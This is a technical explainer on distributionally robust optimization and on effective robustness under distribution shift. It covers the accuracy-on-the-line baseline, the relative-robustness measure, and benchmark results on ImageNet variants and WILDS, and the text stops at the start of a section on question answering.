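# Effective robustness: does distributionally robust training beat the accuracy-on-the-line trend?

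## What do robust training objectives promise under distribution shift?

Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy on data unlike its training data with the accuracy expected from its results on ordinary test data. Researchers use it to find out whether a training method specifically helps models handle distribution shift or just improves accuracy in general. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model for the worst case over a set of possible data distributions, whereas ordinary training minimizes average error on the training data. Whether DRO also yields effective robustness is an empirical question, but the mathematics answers part of it, because the worst-case guarantee covers only the distributions in that set.

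### A classifier away from home

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and returns a label $y$, such as the name of a species. Its builders fit it to labeled examples, which they treat as random draws from a probability distribution over pairs $(x, y)$, called the training distribution. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on a test set of fresh draws from this distribution. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is its accuracy on the same task with data from a different distribution.

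Wildlife cameras give a concrete case. Ecologists leave motion-activated cameras in the wild and use classifiers to sort the pictures, typically training on photographs from existing cameras and then applying the model at new sites. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, turned this into one of ten benchmark datasets, with 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras and 182 species to tell apart. By the count in *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation* (2024), 243 cameras supply the 129,809 training photographs and 48 other cameras supply 42,791 for the OOD test. An ordinarily trained model scored 47.0 on new photographs from the training cameras and 31.0 on photographs from the unfamiliar ones. (The score is macro F1, which combines missed animals and false sightings for each species and then averages over species, so that a rare cat counts as much as a common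 deer.)

Some of a drop like this may come from the new data being harder, rather than from the shift. In an example from Koh and colleagues, individual wheat heads are harder to pick out in fields where wheat grows more densely, even for a model trained on those fields. They were less concerned about this with the cameras, because they had randomly assigned a large number of them to training and testing.

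### What can change

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and a shift can change any of these factors.

The inputs may change while the correct label for each input stays the same. A new camera has different light, a different angle and different vegetation, but a zebra is still labeled a zebra. Label frequencies may also change, as when a species common at one site is rare at the next. In the wildlife data, these two changes occur together. In *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) found a strong correlation between certain cameras and certain species. Since a fixed camera always records the same scenery, a model could lower its training error by associating the scenery with the species, but that association would be useless or harmful at another site.

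A change in the relation between inputs and labels is harder to handle. Suppose two nearly identical antelope species live on the north and south banks of a river. The most probable label for the same blurred photograph then depends on the bank, which no one can learn from northern photographs alone, however carefully they use them.

Finally, the mix of subpopulations may change. Koh and colleagues write the data as a mixture of domains (cameras, hospitals, groups of people), $P = \sum_d q_d P_d$, whose weights $q_d$ differ between training and test. If every test domain occurs in training and only the proportions change, they call this subpopulation shift. If the test domains had zero weight in training, as with new cameras, the problem is domain generalization. A change of mix will usually alter the inputs and the label frequencies as well, so the same shift can fit more than one of these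 four descriptions.

### From the average to the worst case

Training needs a number for how wrong a model is on one example. This is the loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. A common choice for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary method, picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $N$ training examples:

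$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

DRO replaces the single training distribution with a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions, the ambiguity set, and minimizes the largest expected loss over that set:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

(Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since the set may only approach the worst distribution.) *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. DRO methods differ only in their choice of $\mathcal{Q}$, and three choices matter most for classifiers.

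**A divergence ball around the training data.** Here $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every reweighting of the training examples that stays within a fixed distance of equal weights. If example $i$ has weight $q_i$, with the weights summing to one, the chi-squared version described by Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, requires

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (Nq_i - 1)^2 \le \rho,$$

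where the radius $\rho$ sets how far the weights may stray. (Some works, among them *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), omit the factor of one half, so radii do not always carry over from one paper to another.) Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, has a simpler rule: no weight may exceed $1/(\alpha N)$. The worst case then piles as much weight as the cap allows on the examples with the highest losses, and the objective becomes the average loss over the worst-off fraction $\alpha$ of the data. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe it as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ it covers any subpopulation that makes up at least a twentieth of the training distribution, whether or not anyone has thought to label it.

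A ball of this kind limits how much the joint distribution may move but not in which direction, so it includes shifts that nobody expects, and guarding against them may reduce the model's performance. The software library that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *DRO* includes narrower variants of CVaR that confine the shift to the inputs, or to the labels given the inputs.

**Labeled groups.** If the training data carry group labels, $\mathcal{Q}$ can be the set of all mixtures of those groups. A weighted average of group losses never exceeds the largest of them, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on one group and the objective reduces to

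$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) chose group DRO to exclude implausible distributions, using prior knowledge of which groups an ordinary model would neglect. For their Waterbirds dataset, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land, mostly matching the bird's habitat. Bird type and background define four groups, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Those 56 images contribute little to the average loss that ERM minimizes, but they can determine the whole group DRO objective. Group DRO needs the group labels only during training.

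**Small changes to the inputs.** The third kind of ambiguity set moves the examples themselves and leaves their weights alone. Adversarial training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \ell(\theta; x', y)\Big],$$

the loss after someone has altered each input, within a distance $\epsilon$, in the most damaging way. For an image this usually means changes to the pixels too slight for a person to notice. The formula does not look like DRO, but it is. Kuhn and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that averaging the worst nearby loss equals taking the worst case over an ∞-Wasserstein ball, which is the set of distributions one can reach by moving no data point farther than a fixed distance. The worst distribution is the one that sends every point to its own worst neighbor. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) states the same equivalence for classifiers, with the labels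 held fixed.

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, distinguish subpopulation shifts, which change the probabilities of existing data points, from data corruptions, which produce new points. CVaR, the chi-squared ball and group DRO protect against subpopulation shifts, while adversarial training protects against data corruptions, and protection against one does not guarantee protection against the other.

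### Four photographs, two models

A small example shows how the objectives can rank models differently. Two candidate models classify four training photographs by whether they contain a deer. Model A is confident and right on three photographs but badly wrong on the fourth, taken at night, so its losses are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7. Model B has losses of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8.

The average loss is 0.50 for A and 0.65 for B, so ERM selects A. CVaR with $\alpha = 1/2$ caps each weight at $1/(0.5 \times 4) = 1/2$, so the worst case puts half the weight on each of the two highest losses. That gives $(1.7 + 0.1)/2 = 0.90$ for A and $(0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.70$ for B, so CVaR selects B, as it does for every $\alpha$ below 0.7.

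For the chi-squared ball, the worst-case loss equals the mean loss plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the losses, as long as no weight would have to turn negative. At $\rho = 1/2$ that is the mean plus one standard deviation, so A's one very large loss greatly increases its worst-case loss.

| Objective | Model A | Model B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.50 | 0.65 | A |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 1/2$ | 0.90 | 0.70 | B |
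| Chi-squared ball, $\rho = 1/2$ | 1.19 | 0.74 | B |
| Group DRO, night photograph as its own group | 1.70 | 0.80 | B |

Lowering the loss under a robust objective does not have to raise accuracy. If the losses are negative natural logarithms, a loss of 0.6 means that model B gives the correct answer a probability of 0.55, and a loss of 0.8 means 0.45. With only two possible answers, B therefore gets the first three photographs right and the fourth wrong, just as A does. Both models have an accuracy of 75 percent, and their accuracies stay equal under every reweighting of the four photographs. All three robust objectives select B, although it only makes the same mistake less confidently. Training objectives use losses because accuracy changes in jumps and is hard to optimize, but effective robustness is a difference in accuracy.

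### What the guarantee covers

Let $\theta^*$ be a model that attains the minimum in the DRO problem, and let $R^*$ be its worst-case loss. Then for every distribution $Q$ in the ambiguity set,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta^*; x, y)] \le R^*,$$

and no other model in the class has a lower ceiling. As Duchi and Namkoong point out, this follows directly from the definition. It is a real guarantee, and it requires no knowledge of which $Q$ will turn up.

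The guarantee puts no limit on the loss under distributions outside the uncertainty set. This is most of the problem for wildlife cameras. A divergence ball around the training sample contains only reweightings of the photographs in it, so a picture from a new camera has zero weight in every distribution in the ball. Group DRO with cameras as groups covers all mixtures of the old cameras, but a new site is generally not one of them. Training on the hardest old photographs might still help at the new site if the difficulties there are similar, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

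Within the uncertainty set, the guarantee puts an upper bound on a model's expected loss, but it doesn't establish that the model will do better than another. For example, the training distribution is in the set, and model A beats model B there. Duchi and Namkoong state that their formulation does not, on its face, guarantee better performance than ERM for shifts other than the worst case.

Another limitation is that robust training minimizes worst-case loss on the training examples, whereas the user cares about new examples from the same groups or subpopulations. Sagawa and colleagues stress that a low worst-group training loss does not guarantee a low loss on test data, especially for a large neural network, which can fit every training example and so bring both the average and the worst-case training loss close to zero.

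DRO sometimes does well even beyond its guarantee. In one simulation, Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers on 100 points in five dimensions, with a tenth of the labels flipped at random, and then rotated the true boundary between the classes by up to 180 degrees, which changes only the relation of label to input. ERM had the lowest average loss with no rotation, but the order reversed as the rotation grew, and the most robust setting did best under large rotations. By a short calculation, the chi-squared ball they used, with $\rho = 0.5$, extends only to a rotation of about 25 degrees, so the theorem does not cover most of the range. However, the experiment measured hinge loss, which grows with the confidence of a wrong answer, so a less confident classifier has an advantage once the labels begin to reverse. Part of the gain may therefore come from milder errors, as with model B,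 rather than fewer errors.

### Pretraining and the comparison at equal accuracy

Pretraining is another way to seek robustness. Many current models begin with this first round of training on a large and broad collection of data, often for a different task from the one the user has in mind. Fine-tuning then continues the training on the user's own labeled examples, with ERM or a robust objective. Sagawa and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned a standard image network and the language model BERT with each kind of objective. Zero-shot use skips fine-tuning. A model pretrained to match pictures with captions can label a wildlife photograph by checking which species name fits it best, without training on the wildlife dataset. Its ID accuracy still means its accuracy on held-out data from that dataset's training distribution.

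Robust objectives and broad pretraining both change how well a model does on ordinary test data, so comparing OOD scores directly is misleading. A better classifier will often do better on both ordinary and shifted data. A DRO model may give up some average performance to protect its worst cases, and its OOD accuracy may then look poor next to that of an ordinary model with higher ID accuracy. Effective robustness accounts for these differences by measuring OOD accuracy against the level that ordinary models reach at the same ID accuracy. To pass this test, a DRO model must do better on shifted data than an ordinary model of equal ID accuracy, which is a much stricter requirement than a lower worst-case loss.

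## How is effective robustness measured?

Suppose one model classifies 80 percent of ordinary test images correctly and 75 percent of shifted ones, while another scores 90 and 76 percent. The second model has higher OOD accuracy, but it loses 14 points under the shift, while the first loses only 5. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) would like to call the first model more robust. They use this example in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* to show that ID accuracy confounds any comparison of raw OOD scores.

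Ordinary models lose different numbers of points, so comparing the two drops does not fully solve the problem. Comparing models at equal ID accuracy avoids this, but it requires a baseline trend, which is a line fitted to the results of ordinary models.

### Fitting the baseline

The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect many ordinarily trained models, with accuracies ranging from low to high.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on an ID test set and on an OOD test set.
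3. Transform both accuracies with the logit or the probit function.
4. Fit a straight line to the transformed pairs.
5. For the model in question, find the line's value at its ID accuracy, convert this back to a percentage, and subtract it from the model's actual OOD accuracy.

The logit of an accuracy $a$ is $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The probit is $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Both map the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used the probit in *Accuracy on the Line* because a bounded quantity can follow a straight line only over a limited range. But the case for either transform is mostly empirical, because the points fall much closer to a line after it. The transforms also give more weight to gains at high accuracy. On the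 logit scale, going from 90 to 95 percent counts about as much as going from 50 to 68, since each slightly more than doubles the odds of a correct answer.

With logits, the baseline takes the form that Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write as

$$\beta(x) = \operatorname{expit}(w \operatorname{logit}(x) + b),$$

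where $x$ is the ID accuracy, $w$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the fitted line, and expit is the inverse of the logit. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)).$$

The subtraction uses ordinary percentages, so the same distance above the line on the logit scale gives different values of $\rho$ at different accuracies. A model 0.2 logits above the line has a $\rho$ of 5 points where the baseline predicts 50 percent, but 0.9 points where it predicts 95 percent. This makes $\rho$ hard to compare between models with very different accuracies.

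### Why a positive ρ is not enough

A training method could lift a model above the line and still make it worse on shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore define a companion measure, relative robustness. If $f$ is the parent model and $f'$ is the same model with the intervention applied,

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f') - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f).$$

In an invented example, the baseline is $\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{OOD}) = 0.9 \operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ID}) - 0.5$, and a parent model has 80 percent ID and 68 percent OOD accuracy. The logit of 0.80 is 1.386, so the baseline predicts an OOD logit of $0.9 \times 1.386 - 0.5 = 0.748$, or 67.9 percent, which puts the parent almost exactly on the line. A robustly trained version of the parent scores 75 percent ID and 66 percent OOD. The baseline predicts 62.0 percent OOD at that ID accuracy, so the new version's $\rho$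 is $66 - 62.0 = +4.0$ points. Its $\tau$ is $66 - 68 = -2$ points, so switching to it from the parent would produce more errors on the shifted data.

The two measures are linked by simple algebra:

$$\tau(f') = \big[\rho(f') - \rho(f)\big] - \big[\beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f'))\big].$$

The last bracket is the drop in expected OOD accuracy that comes from the lost ID accuracy. In the example it is 5.9 points, while the gain in $\rho$ is only 3.9. An intervention that lowers ID accuracy by five points here has to raise effective robustness by almost six points to keep OOD accuracy unchanged.

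A positive $\tau$ alone is not enough either. If a change to the parent raised its ID accuracy to 85 percent and its OOD accuracy to 74.3 percent, $\tau$ would be +6.3 but $\rho$ would be zero. A user should prefer the new model, but we would expect the same OOD accuracy from any ordinary improvement that reached 85 percent ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore require a useful robustness intervention to have both a positive $\rho$ and a positive $\tau$.

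The two measures can have opposite signs. Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained variants of ResNet-50, a standard image network, averaged a $\rho$ of +4.3 points and a $\tau$ of −8.5 on a test of consistency across neighboring video frames.

$\tau$ depends on the choice of parent, which is not always obvious. A reviewer of the paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, raised the case of an intervention that is itself a new architecture and so has no unmodified version. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compares CLIP, a model pretrained to match pictures with captions, with a "corresponding standard model" and in one case reports a similar $\rho$ but a considerably lower $\tau$. CLIP is not a modified version of that standard model, so $\tau$ here describes the difference between two separate models rather than the effect of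 one change.

### Gaining effective robustness by guessing

Miller and colleagues describe a way to get above the line that involves no robustness. Each of a model's answers is kept with probability $p$ and otherwise replaced with a random guess among the $C$ classes. This changes both accuracies from $a$ to $pa + (1-p)/C$. As $p$ falls, the model's position on a plot of ordinary percentages moves along a straight path toward $(1/C, 1/C)$, the position of pure guessing. The baseline is straight only on the transformed scale, and in ordinary percentages it is a curve that can lie below this path.

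Suppose a ten-class model has 90 percent ID and 80 percent OOD accuracy, and the baseline is a probit line of slope 0.8 that passes through that point. If random guesses replace half of the model's answers, its accuracy falls to 50 percent ID and 45 percent OOD. The baseline predicts 42.7 percent OOD accuracy at 50 percent ID accuracy, so $\rho$ rises from zero to +2.3 points. If guesses replace only a quarter of the answers, the accuracies are 70 and 62.5 percent, and $\rho$ is higher still, at +3.2 points. The value of $\tau$ is −35 points in the first case and −17.5 in the second.

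Such a model has no practical use, and Miller and colleagues call the intervention peculiar because it lowers both accuracies. But it matters for any method that sacrifices ID accuracy, as DRO may, because part of that method's $\rho$ could come from moving down and to the left on the plot. The guessing model shows how large that part might be. If the earlier invented task has ten classes, replacing about 7 percent of the parent's answers with guesses lowers its ID accuracy to 75 percent, the same as the robustly trained version's.

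| Model | ID | OOD | Baseline prediction | $\rho$ | $\tau$ | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 80.0 | 68.0 | 67.9 | +0.1 | n/a | −12.0 |
| Robustly trained version | 75.0 | 66.0 | 62.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | −9.0 |
| Parent with 7 percent guesses | 75.0 | 63.9 | 62.0 | +1.9 | −4.1 | −11.1 |

Random guessing could therefore produce nearly half of the robust model's four points. The other 2.1 points are a real difference between the robust model and the degraded parent, but the original parent is more accurate than both on ordinary and shifted data. So a positive $\rho$ after a loss of ID accuracy is weak evidence by itself. It is much stronger evidence if $\tau$ is also positive, because random guessing cannot make $\tau$ positive as long as the parent does better than chance.

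### Small gaps and high accuracy

The last column of the table is the shift gap, which *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) defines as OOD accuracy minus ID accuracy. A very bad model can have a gap near zero and so look robust. On the invented logit baseline, ordinary models with ID accuracies of 20, 50 and 90 percent have gaps of −5.2, −12.2 and −8.6 points. The weakest model has the smallest gap, although all three have a $\rho$ of zero. *ControlledShifts* (2026), on predicting the paths of road users, also notes that weak predictors can degrade little because they already perform poorly without the shift. It therefore scores quality against a naive baseline and stability against the predictor's own unshifted results.

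Gardner and colleagues found this pattern in experiments with tabular data (records in rows and columns). The robust methods they tested, including DRO, tended to shrink the gap by lowering average ID accuracy rather than by raising OOD accuracy.

Some papers use other measures, occasionally under the same name. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses "effective robustness" for OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, and notes that this differs from the definition of Taori and colleagues. Like the gap, this ratio can improve when a model gets less accurate. In the ten-class example, guessing half the answers changes the gap from −10 to −5 points and raises the ratio from 0.89 to 0.90. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise* (2025) measures how much closer models come to the line of equal ID and OOD accuracy, but it reports the total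 gain in accuracy separately, which would show the guessing model's loss of accuracy. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) gives both $\rho$ and the share of ID accuracy that models keep under the shift.

Neither high effective robustness nor a small gap guarantees high OOD accuracy, as Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. A model with low ID accuracy can be far above the line and still do worse on shifted data than an ordinary model with high ID accuracy. Miller and colleagues recommend that papers report both accuracies and show them in a scatter plot with other relevant models. This is good advice because readers can calculate every measure in this section from the two accuracies and the baseline.

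### Which models and which labels

A model on the baseline has zero effective robustness, so the choice of models used to fit the baseline matters. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, but fitted the line to only 78 of them. These "standard" models were trained on no data beyond the usual 1,000-class training set, and their designers had not aimed at robustness. Including the robust models would have shifted the line toward them and made their advantage look smaller.

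Shi and colleagues had a different purpose, comparing training datasets, and fitted their lines to all the groups together. In one comparison the groups were ordinary ImageNet classifiers, models trained on captioned images from the LAION dataset, and models trained on a mixture of the two. With a single ID test set, the ordinary ImageNet classifiers had an average $\rho$ of −5.05 points over four OOD test sets. Under the rule of Taori and colleagues they would have been close to zero, because they would have defined the line. (Shi and colleagues also found that changing the ID test set can reverse which group looks more robust, and therefore proposed controlling for several ID test sets at once.)

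The baseline models must also cover the range of accuracies being compared. Andreassen and colleagues added several simple, low-accuracy models to their collection for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, so that it ranged from low to high accuracy. This coverage is particularly relevant to DRO because, if a robust objective lowers a model's ID accuracy to 60 percent and every baseline model is above 75, the model's $\rho$ depends on extrapolating the baseline trend.

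ObjectNet, a test set of household objects in varied scenes, shares only 113 classes with ImageNet. Comparing accuracy on those classes with accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes would mix the effect of the shift with that of an easier or harder set of classes. Taori and colleagues therefore computed ID accuracy on the matching subset of ImageNet, and for ObjectNet they restricted a model's predictions to the shared classes.

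Some test sets have broader categories than ImageNet, so several ImageNet classes correspond to one label and evaluators must decide how to combine them. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, found that building a classifier from the test set's own class names gave higher accuracy than combining CLIP's predictions over similar ImageNet classes. The difference was large on the few datasets whose classes did not align well with ImageNet's. Both methods used the same pretrained model, so a gain in $\rho$ from better label names, though useful to the user, is not evidence that the underlying model handles the shift better.

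### Sampling error and poor fits

A test set is a finite sample, so each measured accuracy has sampling error. Miller and colleagues show 95 percent Clopper–Pearson intervals, which give the range of true accuracies compatible with the number of correct answers. Taori and colleagues use the 99.5 percent level. They also refitted the line 1,000 times, each time to a random sample of the standard models drawn with replacement, to see how much it depends on which models are included.

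These errors are not small compared with typical values of $\rho$. One of the video test sets used by Taori and colleagues has 1,109 images. At 66 percent accuracy on a test of that size, the 95 percent interval is about ±2.8 points and the 99.5 percent interval is about ±4.0, which is as large as the $\rho$ of the robust model in the table. With 10,000 images, the intervals shrink to about ±0.9 and ±1.3. Error in ID accuracy adds to this uncertainty, because the baseline prediction in that example shifts by about 1.1 points for each point of ID accuracy. The intervals also don't include variation between repeated training runs, and most points in the plots of Miller and colleagues are single models, not averages over runs.

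A more basic problem arises if the baseline models do not fall on a line. One NeurIPS reviewer doubted that the logit fit was the best way to control for accuracy and asked what to do if it failed on a future dataset. The question was fair, since Taori and colleagues had already needed a line with a bend for ImageNet-A, a test set of images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Another reviewer thought a bad fit might be a good way to identify an interesting new benchmark. Shi and colleagues suggest using the measure only when the quality of the fit is above a set threshold.

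Sometimes ID accuracy does not predict OOD accuracy well enough to fit a trend line. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines data pooled from several sources, where the relation between source and label changes after training. Across five training runs with different random seeds, worst-group accuracy on ID data did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy on OOD data. Effective robustness computed from a line fitted to such points would be mostly noise.

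## How widely does the linear trend hold?

The first clear evidence that ordinary models follow a line closely came from a study of overfitting. Researchers had compared image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for almost ten years, so some of the apparent progress might have come from picking models that happened to suit those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new versions of both test sets.

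### Two rebuilt test sets

They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the same larger collection as the originals. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, asked crowd workers to check them under the original instructions, and kept 10,000.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by roughly 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the rankings hardly changed. AlexNet, an early neural network, came 64th on both the old and the new ImageNet test sets.

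Each point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images. Overfitting should have reduced later models' lead on the new images, because those models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test sets. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, although they acknowledge that this test would miss a form of overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

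ImageNetV2, a new test set for ImageNet, has three versions drawn from the same pool of photographs. Images were chosen for each version according to the share of crowd workers who had picked them as examples of their class, and this small detail of the collection process had a large effect on accuracy. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version that matched the original images in this share, 3.2 points lower on a version with more widely picked images, and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most widely picked images. On all three versions the models' accuracies lay close to a straight line, although the choice of images moved that line up or down by as much as 14 points.

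The trend is closer to linear on the probit scale. In ordinary percentages, the linear fit to the ImageNet results is "new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2". Fisher vectors, a method that preceded convolutional networks, scored 35.1 percent on the old test set, so the formula gives 18.8 percent on the new one. The measured value was 24.1 percent. A probit line drawn through only two other models, AlexNet and the top-ranked network, gives 25.3 percent.

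### From ImageNet to satellites and wildlife

Taori and colleagues fitted their line to 78 standard ImageNet models and tested it on photographs collected in other ways. They report $r^2$, the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. It was 1.00 on ImageNet-V2 (the rebuilt test set), 0.95 on ObjectNet, and, on two sets of video frames, 0.95 for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.83 for YTBB-Robust. They attribute the scatter on YTBB-Robust to categories that correspond poorly to ImageNet's, and perhaps to the small number of images. On ImageNet-A, the line bends at the accuracy of the ResNet-50 that the dataset's makers used to select the images. Weaker models score near chance, while the accuracy of stronger models rises steeply.

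All of these were ImageNet classifiers. Miller and colleagues looked for the trend much more widely, using over 3,000 trained models and 100,000 test-set evaluations of those models and their training checkpoints. For each pair of distributions, they trained models independently on samples from the first and measured accuracy on both. They varied the architecture, the optimization algorithm, the random seed and the amount of data. The models included modern neural networks, nearest neighbors, kernel machines and random forests, which learn in quite different ways.

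| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ on the probit scale | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, rebuilt test set | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes with ImageNet pictures | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, a separate benchmark | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
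| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered objects | Altered lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW-WILDS, satellite images | Later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |

The satellite result is particularly relevant to DRO because it shows that the trend is not limited to average accuracy. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the OOD images from 2016 to 2018, and each model is scored by its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst.

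The linear trend is much weaker for the wildlife photographs. For models trained only on those photographs, the line leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained, and models pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line. Miller and colleagues found no precise trend on a few other shifts, including tissue slides from a new hospital.

$R^2$ also depends on how much the models differ in accuracy. Suppose their distances from the line have a standard deviation of 0.05 on the probit scale, which is about 1.4 percentage points near 80 percent accuracy. If the line's predictions for these models have a standard deviation of 0.7, $R^2$ is 0.995. For more similar models, whose predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the same distances give an $R^2$ of 0.80. A collection that runs from nearest neighbors to the best neural networks will therefore have a high $R^2$, even if the line poorly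 predicts small differences between good models.

### Moving along the line

Miller and colleagues also changed one aspect of training at a time, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. They varied model size, the optimizer and regularization (penalties and other methods that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely). They also tested networks after every pass through the training data and trained models on random subsets of 1 to 80 percent of it. These changes had large effects on accuracy, but in each experiment the models stayed on the original line, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. The same held for CINIC-10, artificial fog, the rendered objects and the satellite images.

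Moving along the line can be very useful. On ImageNet-V2, AlexNet has an accuracy of 44.0 percent, and ResNet-152, a much deeper network, has 67.0 percent. ResNet-152's accuracy on the original test set is 78.3 percent, and at that accuracy the two-point probit line from above, which was drawn without ResNet-152, gives 66.7 percent on ImageNet-V2. ResNet-152 therefore has a $\rho$ of only about 0.3 points, and almost all of the 23-point gain was predictable from ID accuracy.

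The same reasoning applies when a robust model loses ID accuracy. Stopping training early or using less data also lowers ID accuracy, and it lowers OOD accuracy by the amount the linear trend predicts. If a DRO objective affects a model in much the same way, both accuracies will fall along the same line, and the model will gain no effective robustness.

### The correlation property

To state the pattern precisely, Miller and colleagues define a correlation property. Take a training distribution $D$, a shifted distribution $D'$ and a family of models $\mathcal{M}$. With accuracy as the measure, the property holds to within $\alpha$ if there is an increasing function $\gamma$ such that, for every model $f$ in the family,

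$$\left|\gamma(\mathrm{acc}_D(f)) - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)\right| \le \alpha.$$

When $\gamma$ is the baseline trend, the left side is the absolute value of $\rho(f)$, so the property means that every model in the family has an effective robustness between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, inclusive.

They conjecture that the property holds to within one percentage point for the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, and likewise for ImageNet-V2 and FMoW-WILDS, with

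$$\gamma(a) = \Phi\big(\text{slope} \cdot \Phi^{-1}(a) + \text{offset}\big).$$

This is a much stronger claim than a high $R^2$, because one model two points off the line would refute it. It is also hard to check because CIFAR-10.1 has only 2,000 images. For one model with 93.0 percent accuracy on it, Recht and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval from 91.8 to 94.1, which is wider than the conjectured band.

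The conjecture covers only models trained by ERM on the training distribution. This restriction is necessary because ImageNet models applied zero-shot to CIFAR-10 follow another line. A DRO model far above the line would therefore not contradict the conjecture. Miller and colleagues thought that a stronger version might be true, covering all "useful" models trained only on ID data, but they had no satisfactory definition of "useful" that excluded tricks like random guessing. An accurate DRO model well above the line would be evidence against that stronger version.

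Checking whether a new shift follows the linear trend normally requires labeled OOD data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a test for neural networks that needs no labels, based on how often two models give the same answer. On eight datasets, where ID and OOD accuracy had a strong linear relation, ID and OOD agreement did too, with almost the same slope and intercept. Where the relation between accuracies was weak, the relation between agreement rates was similarly weak.

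### Question answering

Language tasks also show the trend, with more scatter. SQuAD is a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and each answer is a stretch of text from the passage. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) collected new questions about passages from four sources, using the same procedure for each so that only the kind of text differed. They then tested over 100 models from the public SQuAD leaderboard. Some of the researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set. The scores are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between the given and correct answers.

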